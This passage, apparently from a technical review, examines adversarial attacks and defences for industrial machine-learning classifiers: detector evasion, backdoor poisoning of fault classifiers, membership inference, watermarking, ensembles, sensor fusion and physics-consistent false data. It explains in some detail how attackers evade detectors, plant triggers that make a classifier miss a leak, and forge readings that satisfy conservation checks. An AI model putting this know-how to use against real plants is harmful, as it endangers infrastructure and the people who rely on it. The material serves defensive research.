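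Weak test attacks explain part of this. One detector, a second network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of attacks by FGSM and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses gradients to choose a few input features to change. Against Carlini–Wagner, it caught 81% of attacks and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner combined them into one model with an extra class for "attack". Its score was:

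G_attack = (Z_D + 1) × the highest class score

The detector's raw output, Z_D, is above zero when it raises an alarm. As long as the highest score among the original classes is positive, the combined model's extra class scores highest exactly when the detector raises an alarm. An ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on the combined model therefore finds inputs that fool the classifier without setting off the detector.

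The table shows how far an attacker had to change an image, as an average L2 distance.

| Detector | Caught when the attacker was unaware | Change needed without the detector | Change needed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "attack" class, digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network, digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers, photographs | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Comparison with training data, digits | Effective | 2.05 | 3.81 |

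Only the last detector forced attackers to make changes large enough for people to start noticing. It didn't work on photographs, where attacked images looked more typical of the training data than the originals 80% of the time.

Attackers didn't need the detector's parameters either. In one test, Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the "attack" class defence on separate halves of the data and attacked one copy using only the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same as without the defence, and needed changes to the inputs only 4% larger.

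Another detector used PCA to find unusual patterns in attacked digits, but the difference came mainly from border pixels, which are almost always black in the dataset's real digits and slightly grey in attacked ones. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged to avoid detection. A similar problem could arise in a plant if a valve stays in one position throughout the training data, because a detector might learn to treat any change in the valve's reading as a sign of an attack.

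One detector initially seemed to survive, still catching 60% of attacks on the combined model. It switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner found that the search for attacks was failing because its objective was badly scaled, so they switched to a different one. They eventually defeated all ten detectors. By their count, five had added no robustness, three had added a little and two had helped only on simple datasets.

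These results show that a high detection rate against attackers who don't know about the detector is poor evidence that it will catch attackers who do. They don't prove that detection is impossible, because they cover only early detectors for small images.

### Four defences for malware detection

Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, tested feature squeezing and three other defences on a malware detector that counts how often a program makes each of 491 kinds of system call. They attacked it with JSMA, adding calls but never removing them, so that the malware would still work. The table shows the percentage of files that each version of the detector flagged, calculated from the published results.

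| Defence | Clean files | Unaltered malware | Altered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 88.3 | 30.4 |
| Adversarial training | 0.5 | 88.8 | 93.1 |
| Defensive distillation | 57.2 | 57.3 | 57.7 |
| Feature squeezing | 41.4 | 43.8 or 56.2 | 55.4 |
| Dimensionality reduction (PCA) | 32.6 | 91.4 | 91.3 |

Every defence caught more altered malware than the undefended detector did. Distillation raised the detection rate from 30.4% to 57.7%, but the distilled detector flagged clean files and malware at almost exactly the same rate, so it did no better than chance, which the detection rate alone would not have shown.

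Feature squeezing was little better. The paper's table lists 43.8% of unaltered malware as correctly unflagged, which would mean that the detector flagged the other 56.2% as tampered with, but in the text 43.8% seems to be the detection rate. Under either reading, the detector would be unusable because it flagged 41% of clean files. PCA caught over 91% of both kinds of malware, but it flagged nine times as many clean files as the undefended detector.

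Adversarial training looks much the best, though the test favoured it. Huang and colleagues trained it on examples from the same kind of attack that they used in the test, and they say themselves that its performance drops against other methods. They also removed duplicates from its data, so it may not have faced exactly the same test files as the others. (Its false-alarm rate is 0.5% in the table but 0.2% in the text.)

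### Normalising vibration signals

*Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Chen and Yan, 2021) proposes data normalisation as a defence, which is even simpler than rounding. Chen and Yan trained six networks to recognise nine bearing faults and normal operation from vibration signals, and each was more than 99% accurate without an attack. Five resisted targeted attacks fairly well, but PGD made the sixth, AlexNet, give the attacker's chosen answer 96.5% of the time. The five robust networks all used data normalisation, so Chen and Yan proposed adding it as a defensive layer to networks that lacked it. The layer subtracts the average of a batch of signals, divides by their spread, then rescales and shifts the result.

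Adding this normalisation layer to AlexNet reduced the attacks' success, and removing normalisation from the other networks increased it by varying amounts. The results for untargeted attacks did not show the same benefit. PGD caused errors on 92% to nearly 100% of signals for all five networks that already had normalisation. Under FGSM, AlexNet was the most robust of the six, with errors on 66% of signals compared with 80% to 98% for the others.

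Normalisation is unlikely to remove an attack. With a fixed mean and spread, it only shifts and rescales the signal, so the attacker's change remains at a different scale.

Some of the apparent resistance to targeted attacks may also come from poor attacks. On the CNN1d network, one-step FGSM succeeded on 19% of signals and many-step PGD on none. PGD's changes had roughly five times as much energy as FGSM's, so PGD should have succeeded more often. A one-step attack beating a many-step one is one of the signs of gradient masking listed in the 2018 re-evaluation.

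### Intrusion detection in a water plant

In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) studied intrusion detection for critical national infrastructure. They simulated the chlorination of drinking water and trained models to recognise intrusions from data such as tank level, temperature and pump voltage. They measured how vulnerable the models are but didn't test any defences.

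The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) for two of the models. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random intrusion higher than a random normal record, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

| Model | No attack | JSMA | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.703 | 0.423 |
| Neural network | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.743 |

FGSM did far more damage than JSMA to logistic regression, but slightly less to the neural network. So even without a defence, testing with only one attack can give the wrong idea of which model is safer. AUC covers all possible alarm thresholds, so its drop means that operators could not restore the original performance by moving the threshold.

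Missed intrusions also increased faster than false alarms under FGSM, but not under JSMA. Moradpoor and colleagues consider missed intrusions the more serious error in a water plant, but they also describe an earlier study on a physical water-treatment testbed, where attackers increased a detection system's false alarms by up to 80%. The researchers in that study wrote nine checks based on the plant's design, which raised no false alarms but also failed to detect the attacks.

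## Poisoning, model theft and data leakage

Adversarial training, input cleaning and detection are designed to protect an intact model from altered inputs. They do little for a model that an attacker corrupted before deployment. Some also make a model easier to corrupt or more likely to leak information about its training data.

### A backdoor in a fault classifier

Suppose an attacker can alter some of a fault classifier's training data and wants the classifier to miss a leak. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as an unusual pattern in one sensor, adds it to some windows of sensor data that show a leak, and changes their labels to "normal". The classifier fits these windows most easily by treating the trigger as a sign of normal operation. Once in use, it reports ordinary leaks correctly but reports normal operation when the trigger appears.

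Clean accuracy barely changes, because the test windows don't contain the trigger. Even if a similar pattern appeared by chance in one test window in 1,000, the backdoor could lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Evasion tests can also miss the backdoor. An attack limited to 0.3 standard deviations can't include a trigger that moves one sensor by 2. A smaller trigger could also be missed, because the test counts the windows the attack breaks without checking whether a single pattern breaks them all. Adversarial training doesn't solve this either. It treats every label as correct, so it trains the network to give the attacker's label for each poisoned window and for everything within the budget around it.

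In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) planted a backdoor in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network classified 79.3% of ordinary images and 48.9% of PGD-attacked images correctly, accuracies that would look unremarkable for a robust network. But it gave the attacker's chosen label to 99.9% of images with the trigger.

The attack was "clean-label", meaning that it didn't change any labels. The trigger appears only on examples that really belong to the attacker's chosen class, such as windows of normal operation, so someone checking the labels would find nothing wrong. This is harder than an attack with false labels because the examples already contain real evidence of their class, so the network relies less on the trigger.

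### Four defences against poisoning

| Defence | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Poisoned examples look unusual inside a network | Correctly labelled examples with a trigger |
| Trigger search | A search can reconstruct the trigger from the finished model | Complex triggers, and poisoning without a trigger |
| Pruning | The backdoor uses neurons that clean data rarely activates | Backdoors that share neurons with the normal task |
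| Provenance checks | Data from a trusted source is honest | False sensor readings and dishonest labels from authorised staff |

Weng and colleagues tested two filters for poisoned examples. The first, spectral signatures, measures how a network's neurons respond to each example of a suspected class and removes the examples furthest from the average. The second, activation clustering, splits the class into two groups and removes the more suspicious one. Both tests favoured the defender, who knew which class the attacker had chosen when using spectral signatures and which group held more poisoned examples when using activation clustering.

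When 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set was given false labels, 81.6% of the images that spectral signatures removed were poisoned, as were all of those that clustering removed. Against the clean-label attack on an adversarially trained network, about 50% of the images each filter removed were poisoned. Removing images at random from the poisoned class would do about as well, because CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes and 5% of the training set is half of one class.

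| Training set poisoned | Random removal | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 50.1% | 48.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

The comparison changes the labels and the training method together, so it doesn't show which change defeated the filters. On CIFAR-10, even falsely labelled images got past both filters when they made up only 0.5% of the training set.

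Filtering can also remove useful data. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences affect other risks, notes that removing some outliers lowers a model's accuracy. In a plant, those outliers may be the only recordings of a rare fault.

Trigger search works on the finished model. One method, neural cleansing, looks for input changes that could be triggers, then retrains the model on randomly labelled examples that contain them, so that they no longer predict a particular label. In Weng and colleagues' tests on ordinary networks, it cut the success rate of a simple trigger to 2.3% or less, but a complex one still worked about 40% of the time.

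Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data. Neurons that respond to rare faults would also be inactive on most plant recordings, so an engineer who prunes a fault classifier needs to check afterwards that it still detects each fault.

Provenance checks, such as digital signatures and access logs, can show whether anyone changed the data after recording, but not whether the sensor's reading was true. Checks on the data also miss attacks that alter the training program, which Pauling and colleagues describe as extremely powerful and very hard to defend against.

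No defence is likely to catch every backdoor. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical study of attacks and defences, cites research on planting backdoors with cryptographic schemes. It also cites a proof that designing a backdoor defence is computationally infeasible for some classes of model, although defences do exist for classes of limited complexity.

### Adversarial training and backdoors

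Weng and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training makes backdoors easier to plant. They put a small sticker in the corner of some training images from the attacker's target class, left the labels unchanged, and trained one network normally and another on PGD attacks. The table shows the percentage of test images with the sticker that each network assigned to the target class.

| Images | Ordinary training, 5% poisoned | Adversarial training, 5% poisoned | Ordinary training, 1% poisoned | Adversarial training, 1% poisoned |
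|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2 | 67.2 | 8.4 | 52.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1 | 99.9 | 15.2 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet | 3.9 | 65.4 | 0.6 | 20.8 |

Adversarial training made the backdoor much more effective on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, even a one-pixel trigger worked 69.8% of the time, compared with 31.1% after ordinary training. A certified method based on interval bounds also raised the attack's success rate on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%.

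Weng and colleagues think this happens because a robust network relies less on faint patterns and more on strong, visible features, and a trigger is a strong feature that always appears with the same label. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from maps of which pixels influenced the networks' answers, and a reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that it rested on a single image example.

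One of their results also suggests that robustness isn't the only factor in how well a backdoor works. Adding a "denoising" layer to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave it no robustness to PGD, yet raised the backdoor's success rate from 64.1% to 99.6%. On MNIST, a network with both adversarial training and this layer was robust, but the backdoor worked only 20.8% of the time, not much more than on the ordinary network.

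The NeurIPS meta-review interprets the findings more narrowly, saying that robust models use different features and therefore pick up triggers more readily when these agree with the class label. This seems the safer conclusion, because the main comparison used only clean-label attacks. When the attacker could change labels, the simple sticker already worked at least 98% of the time on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, so adversarial training could hardly have raised that rate.

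The type of adversarial training also matters. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* found that training on common kinds of change helps only against certain triggers. According to the paper's abstract, training on spatial changes, which move parts of the image, gives notable protection against common patch triggers. This may be because a small L-infinity budget excludes patches, which make a large change in a small area.

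Adversarial training can help a defender remove a backdoor. Neural cleansing cut the complex trigger's success rate from 92.7% to 1.2% on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% on the ordinary one. Part of this difference may come from the type of poisoning, because the ordinary network was trained on falsely labelled images. Weng and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training with neural cleansing.

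### Adversarial training and data leakage

Membership inference relies on models being more confident about examples they trained on. In the simplest version, the attacker submits a record and guesses that it was in the training set if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. If half of the records tested were in the training set, random guessing is right 50% of the time.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested this attack on networks with six defences, three of them certified. They also tried a stronger version that applies an evasion attack to the record before measuring the confidence. They chose the thresholds that gave the attacks their best results, so their figures are close to a worst case for these methods. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for the better of the two versions.

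| Data | Ordinary training | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 57.4 | 75.7 |
| Faces (Yale Face) | 55.9 | 68.8 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 57.1 | 64.5 |
| Smartphone motion sensors | 55.4 | 60.1 |

The increase is smallest on the motion-sensor data, which is the most similar to plant data.

Most of the CIFAR-10 result arises because the robust network is much less robust on new data. After a PGD attack, it still classified 96.1% of its training images correctly but only 46.6% of the test images. An attacker who guesses "training set" whenever the network classifies an attacked image correctly, and "test set" otherwise, would be right for 96.1% of training images and 53.4% of test images, an average of 74.7%. The same calculation gives 59.3% for the motion sensors. Both estimates are close to the measured figures.

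Song and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes each training example more influential, because the network has to fit a whole region around it. They tested this by retraining networks without particular examples, and confidence in those examples changed more for the robust network. Leakage on CIFAR-10 also rose with the perturbation budget used in training, from 66.5% correct guesses at 2/255 to 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255.

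Song and colleagues' conclusion that all six defences increase leakage is too broad. It holds on the face images, where one certified method raised the share of correct guesses to 76.1%. But on Fashion-MNIST, the three certified methods lowered that share from 57.1% to between 50.6% and 52.7%. Song and colleagues attribute this to the networks fitting their training data poorly, which is consistent with the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images being 6 to 18 points lower.

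Another training method improved both robustness and privacy by penalising the network when its scores for ordinary and attacked images follow different distributions. On Fashion-MNIST, this raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 68.1% to 78.7% and cut the share of correct membership guesses from 64.5% to 51.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 87.0%. Song and colleagues leave open whether the conflict between robustness and privacy is fundamental, and this result suggests that at least part of it is avoidable.

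Dividing a model's scores by a temperature can reduce leakage by making its confidence less informative. But this never changes the predicted class, so an attacker could still check whether an evasion attack changes the model's answer.

*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports that earlier tests may severely underestimate the risk of membership inference, partly because average results hide the records at greatest risk. It also finds existing defences less effective than their designers had reported.

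This will be a minor risk for many plants, because the attacker must already have the record. It could matter if a successful guess confirmed that a particular incident had happened at the plant.

### Watermarks and model theft

An attacker who wants a model to practise on can copy the target directly, for example by breaking into a device or bribing an employee, or can train a substitute on the target's answers, which is called model extraction. According to Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, defences can detect or slow model extraction but cannot prevent it. Some owners therefore mark their models so that they can later prove theft.

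Szyller and Asokan tested three ways to prove ownership. The first, a watermark, is a backdoor that the owner plants using 100 unrelated images with random labels. A copy of the model should reproduce those labels. The second, radioactive data, is a set of training images with tiny changes. A model trained on them should have a lower loss on the changed versions than on the originals. The third, dataset inference, leaves the data unchanged and checks whether a suspect model responds to the owner's training records as the original model does.

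They combined each method with adversarial training and with differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can affect the model. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, private training guarantees:

Pr[A(D) ∈ Q] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ Q] + δ

Here A is the training process, Q is any set of possible models, δ is a very small probability and ε is a privacy budget, not a perturbation budget. The usual method limits each record's effect on every training step and adds noise. Szyller and Asokan used ε = 3, so, ignoring δ, one record can make an outcome at most about 20 times more likely. That would still allow a membership attack to be right 95% of the time, although real attacks are usually much less accurate.

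They trained over 1,000 networks in total, with ten runs for each pair of protections. These are the averages on Fashion-MNIST.

| Proof of ownership | Used alone | With private training | With adversarial training | Accuracy under attack with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.69 |
| Watermark, share reproduced | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Radioactive data, loss difference | 0.191 | 0.11 | 0.000 | 0.69 |
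| Dataset inference, p-value | Below 10⁻³⁰ | Below 10⁻³⁰ | Below 10⁻³⁰ | High |

Private training largely erased the watermark because the watermark depends on the network memorising 100 unusual images. Adversarial training left the watermark intact, but the network became easier to attack. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the watermark's randomly labelled images sit close to ordinary ones inside the network, so an evasion attack can find a wrong answer nearby. Adversarial training removed the radioactive mark, which consists of small changes much like those of an evasion attack.

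The watermark also lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, from 0.82 to 0.65. The 0.82 is suspiciously high, because Song and colleagues' much larger network reached only 0.47 against a smaller perturbation budget. Szyller and Asokan may have used a weak attack or measured the budget in a more lenient norm. The drop is still evidence of a conflict, but both figures probably overstate robustness.

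Weakening one protection did not give a good balance. Training the watermark separately, without the privacy noise, restored it to 0.99 on Fashion-MNIST, though Szyller and Asokan question whether the resulting model is still private. Separate training did not resolve the conflict with adversarial training.

Dataset inference avoided all these conflicts but sometimes wrongly flagged models as stolen when they had been trained on separate data from the same distribution. Two plants of the same design could produce data similar enough to cause this error.

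These conflicts can arise without the plant's knowledge if one company sells the data, another trains the model and a third uses it. A supplier's watermark might weaken the model's resistance to evasion, so an operator who relies on adversarial training should ask whether the model is watermarked. Szyller and Asokan add that such conflicts may not matter for a system without a user-facing interface, because some of these attacks then fall outside the threat model.

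Since the watermark is a backdoor, the private-training result might point to a defence against poisoning, but probably only against some kinds. The watermark's labels are random, so the network must memorise each image separately, whereas a trigger that always appears with the same label pushes the network in one direction. Szyller and Asokan explain the radioactive mark's survival under private training this way, and an attacker's trigger could survive for the same reason.

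### Predicting which protections conflict

Duddu and colleagues try to explain these interactions through overfitting and memorisation. They measure overfitting as the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record:

mem = P(correct label, trained with the record) − P(correct label, trained without it)

If a classifier recognises a rare fault with probability 0.95 after training on the fault's only recording, and 0.10 without it, the memorisation score for that recording is the difference, 0.85. A model can memorise records without overfitting, for instance if those records lie close to the boundary between classes but the test data are easy to separate.

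The framework lists factors that affect overfitting and memorisation, such as model size, and how each defence and risk relates to them. If a defence increases a factor that also increases a risk, the risk should rise. These are the factors that link adversarial training to membership inference, except for two that describe only the dataset.

| Factor | With adversarial training | Effect on membership inference |
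|---|---|---|
| Difference between predictions on training data and other data | Larger | Raises it |
| Model size | Needs to be larger | Raises it |
| Reliance on features that stay stable across datasets | Greater | Lowers it |
| Distance of training data from the decision boundary | Greater | Lowers it |

Two factors predict more leakage and two predict less. Leakage mostly increased in the experiments, so the first two seem to have the stronger effect, but nobody could have predicted this from the directions alone. Duddu and colleagues used the framework to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and they report that experiments confirmed both. This is encouraging, but two cases are too few to show how often the framework's predictions fail.

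According to the framework, classes with few examples, such as rare faults, gain less robustness from adversarial training and less privacy from private training. Poisoned examples are also harder to notice in these classes.

The effect of differential privacy also depends on where an engineer applies it. Szyller and Asokan cite a method that uses it to certify robustness by limiting the influence of each pixel. The method protects the model's answer from changes to the input but doesn't limit the influence of each training record. Song and colleagues found that it increased membership leakage.

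*Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing interactions between defences and risks, builds on Duddu and colleagues' explanation. It adds that other factors, including model size, dataset size and distance to the decision boundary, still lack a comprehensive evaluation. That would be a large task because ten protections form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each combination could behave differently on another dataset.

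## Combining defences

Developers can combine several defences so that each covers what the others miss. This works if the defences fail on different attacks, but they often fail on the same ones. An attacker who knows about the defences can also search for an input that gets past them all.

### Adversarial training on rounded readings

Pozdnyakov and colleagues built the combined defence in the plant benchmark by adding FGSM changes of 0.1 to the training windows and then rounding them. They expected rounding to weaken the attack, so that the network could become robust and still learn to tell the faults apart.

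With 32 rounding levels, the TCN's clean accuracy was 0.79, hardly better than the 0.77 from PGD training alone. With 256 levels it was 0.89, but accuracy fell to 0.42 under a PGD attack at the largest budget.

The success of the finer grid doesn't fit the researchers' explanation. If the grid covers eight standard deviations, its 256 levels are about 0.031 apart, so rounding leaves most of a 0.1 change in place. Rounding may instead help by varying the size of the change, since 0.1 becomes either three or four grid steps (0.094 or 0.125). The network can then no longer rely on recognising changes of one exact size, as it probably did after FGSM training alone.

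The combination protects less well than Pozdnyakov and colleagues say. They except only PGD at large budgets from their claim that it protects well against most attacks, but it does worse under PGD than PGD training alone even at a budget of 0.06, a fifth of the maximum (0.68 against 0.76). On the MLP, the combination also does poorly at the largest budget under Carlini–Wagner (0.48) and the transfer attack (0.52).

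Based on the TCN's clean accuracy and its lowest accuracy under attack, the combination diagnoses more windows correctly overall than PGD training unless more than 29% of windows are under attack. This makes it attractive for everyday use, but correct diagnoses on ordinary days don't make up for a wrong one during a real fault, which is when an attacker can choose to strike.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues didn't report results for rounding combined with PGD training, which would be an obvious next test. According to *Landseer* (2026), existing methods combine at most two defences, and researchers have no systematic way to measure the effect of adding more.

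### Attacking every part at once

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested combinations of weak defences against an attacker who knows about all of them. To this attacker, the combination is just one larger model. When the defence consists of several classifiers, the attacker minimises:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), t)

The first term is the size of the change. J is a penalty that falls as classifier Fⱼ moves towards the attacker's chosen answer t, and the sum covers every classifier. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each step can move all the classifiers towards t at once. With several detectors, the attacker lowers whichever detector's output is highest. Once the highest output is below the alarm level, all the others are too.

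The table shows the average L2 change that the attacks needed.

| Combined defence | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding and smoothing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Rounding and smoothing | Photographs | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| One general and 20 specialist classifiers | Digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three separate detectors | Photographs | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

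Rounding and smoothing should complement each other, since rounding removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The attack still beat the pair on every image. On photographs, it needed a smaller change than it did against rounding alone. An extra defence shouldn't make an attack easier, so the search against rounding alone was probably poor. The detector also rated the attacked photographs as less suspicious than unaltered ones, with an average score of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

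He et al. conclude that combining weak defences doesn't significantly improve robustness. This is a little harsh for digits, where the first combination more than tripled the change needed for a successful attack. They call even this larger change very small, but Carlini and Wagner considered a change of 3.81 on digits large enough for people to start noticing.

A linear example helps explain why extra defences add little. Suppose that fooling each part of a defence requires a change of length 1 in a particular direction. If the directions are at right angles to each other, fooling four parts requires a change of length √4, or 2. If the directions are the same, a change of length 1 fools all four. The attack becomes much harder only if the directions oppose each other, so that changing an input to fool the classifier also tends to set off the detector.

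*ATHENA* (2020) reports that two or three input transformations are rarely effective against every kind of attack, so it trains many classifiers, each on differently transformed data, and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. But *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested transformation-based ensembles against adaptive attacks and found them less robust than expected.

A combined defence can do well against a standard set of attacks and still be less robust than it appears. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined one ensemble and found that gradient masking had inflated its high score against AutoAttack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked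 on all thirteen, so each new combination needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

Results on ensembles in computer security are mixed. *CARE* (2024) concludes from earlier work that it is unclear whether ensembles make a system more robust. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) cites one study of network intrusion detectors in which ensembles helped and another in which they didn't necessarily do better than single models.

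### When detectors miss the same attacks

If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. But if half of each detector's misses are attacks that the other two also miss, 5% get past all three, 50 times as many. Adding more detectors that also miss these attacks would not reduce that 5%.

False alarms add up as well. If each of three detectors flags 1% of ordinary windows and any one of them can raise the alarm, the combined rate can reach 3%, or 43 false alarms a day at one window a minute. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would raise the share of attacks missed from 0.1% to 2.8%, even if the detectors' misses are independent.

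Models trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses because they learn the same convenient patterns, such as two sensors usually moving together, and lack examples of the same rare conditions. A poisoned dataset can also put the same backdoor in all of them. In the plant benchmark, a transfer attack based on a simple substitute network lowered the scores of three very different classifiers from about 0.90 to between 0.52 and 0.54 at a budget of 0.03.

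He and colleagues measured this overlap by designing attacks for one detector and trying them on two others.

| Attack designed for | Also fools the image detector | Also fools the inner-layer detector | Also fools the training-data detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that reads the image | – | 43% | 96% |
| Detector that reads the network's inner layers | 51% | – | 92% |
| Detector that compares inputs with training data | 21% | 18% | – |

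In Carlini and Wagner's tests, attacks that ignored the inner-layer detector fooled it 19% of the time. Designing the attack to fool the image detector more than doubled that rate, while designing it to fool the training-data detector left the rate unchanged. How often an attack designed for one detector also fools another therefore varies a lot between pairs, and an engineer would have to measure this before relying on a combination.

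*NatGVD* (2025) gives similar figures for three models that detect security flaws in program code. Its attack evaded the individual models 33%, 53% and 36% of the time, and evaded the combination 16.9% of the time. If the combination raises an alarm whenever any model does, the attack would have evaded it only 6.4% of the time had the models' misses been independent. The combination's evasion rate was still about half that of the best single model, but *NatGVD* warns that the combination can produce too many false alerts for practical use.

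Adversarial training on the same attack did better in that study, cutting one model's evasion rate from 47.5% to 7.5% on a different test set. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026), combining evidence from several detectors on a network of connected devices improved detection, but most configurations still caught fewer than 80% of attacks.

### A second source of evidence

Two networks that read the same camera image can make the same mistake, whereas a radar provides separate evidence. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) applies this idea to an uncrewed research vessel off Plymouth. Its method, Data Fusion Cyber Resilience, combines a camera, radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast details such as their identity, position and size.

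The system checks whether several sensors report the same object, whether the positions match, and whether the size a ship broadcasts fits its radar echo. Each check raises or lowers the system's confidence that the object exists:

C = C₀ + δ₁s₁ + δ₂s₂ + δ₃s₃, kept between 0 and 1

C₀ is the original confidence, s is +1 for a passed check and −1 for a failed one, and the developer chooses the adjustments δ. If each adjustment is 0.3, a false object's confidence drops from 0.5 to zero when it fails two checks and the third doesn't apply.

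The table shows the mean squared error of the confidence under attack, where zero is perfect.

| Attack | No defence | Fusion | Best other defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes throughout the image | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch in the camera image | 0.254 | 0 | 0.199 (adversarial training) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0 | – |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | – |
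| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | – |

Fusion worked perfectly against the patch because the patch affected only the camera, and neither radar nor AIS confirmed the false object. Adversarial training was a fairly weak comparison because it used only 197 attacked examples. Fusion also scored perfectly against spoofing with one false contact, but with three it reduced the error by only 20%, probably because false AIS and radar contacts can confirm each other.

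JPEG compression worked better than fusion against changes throughout the image, perhaps because the sensors weren't fully separate at that point. The system combines the camera, radar and AIS displays into one image, which three networks of the same design then read, so altering that image can affect all three at once. The same problem could arise in a plant if several sensors send their data through one gateway.

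Cross-checking can also lower the system's confidence in a real object that only one sensor detects. In 300 unattacked scenes, fusion lowered the average error from 0.171 to 0.121, but the errors were more spread out, so confidence in some real objects probably fell. A system that cross-checks instruments could miss a small leak near a single instrument for the same reason.

Some sources of evidence are harder to falsify together than others. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that checks a ship's reported position by matching the shoreline detected by radar to an electronic chart. Falsifying the position signal doesn't change the radar image of the coast. The system detected simulated spoofing in data recorded at sea.

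### False readings that obey the physics

Conservation laws allow similar checks inside a plant. If 10 litres of water a second flow into a junction and 6 and 4 flow out through two pipes, changing the inflow reading to 9 creates a discrepancy of 1 litre a second. But an attacker who controls two of the meters can also change the 6 to 5, and the readings balance again. The check is reliable only if the attacker can't alter enough meters to restore the balance.

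In *ConAML*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied false readings that satisfy such equations. On a simulated power grid, a neural network normally detected false data with 98.3% accuracy. An attacker who knew the network and all 46 readings, and could alter 10 of them, reduced this to 0% without violating the physical equations. The equations made the false data 38% smaller than in an unrestricted attack, but only 12% smaller when 15 readings were altered.

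Physical limits can rule out an attack. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) tested attacks on data from a water-treatment testbed, with no limit on the size of the changes. In some cases, an attack could not both fool the detector and have its intended physical effect. A second defence is valuable when it creates this kind of conflict between the attacker's goals. But the tests covered only attacks already in the dataset, and the paper says that others might succeed.

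Engineers should probably write physical consistency checks as explicit equations instead of expecting a network to learn them. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, sent four published anomaly detectors false readings that violated the physics of the plant. Three of the four were vulnerable, even though they had originally performed well.

Even an explicit check has to tolerate measurement noise. If a check on a tank ignores discrepancies of up to 0.5 litres a second, an attacker could hide 1,800 litres of extra inflow in an hour. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) therefore calculates whether an attacker who stays within the limits of both the physics and the anomaly detector could push the system into an unsafe state before an alarm. This is more informative to a plant engineer than a detection rate because it accounts for the possible damage.

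Physical checks can also work alongside learned defences. *Baiting AI* (2026) suggests giving industrial controllers lightweight, easily interpreted alarms that go off when readings change faster than a set limit. Among the learned defences it compares, a combination of several networks, adversarial training and a detector trained by reinforcement learning best balanced detection against false alarms.

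### Protection systems and operators

A conventional shutdown system with its own pressure sensor and a fixed limit uses neither the classifier's input nor its output, so fooling the classifier doesn't disable it. That independence is lost if both use the same sensor, or if the classifier can change the limit. A vote among three redundant sensors forces an attacker to alter two of them, but it gives little protection if all three send their readings through one compromised gateway.

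A shutdown system also covers only part of what a fault classifier does. It acts when a reading crosses its limit, so it may not respond to a slow fault that the classifier would have caught early.

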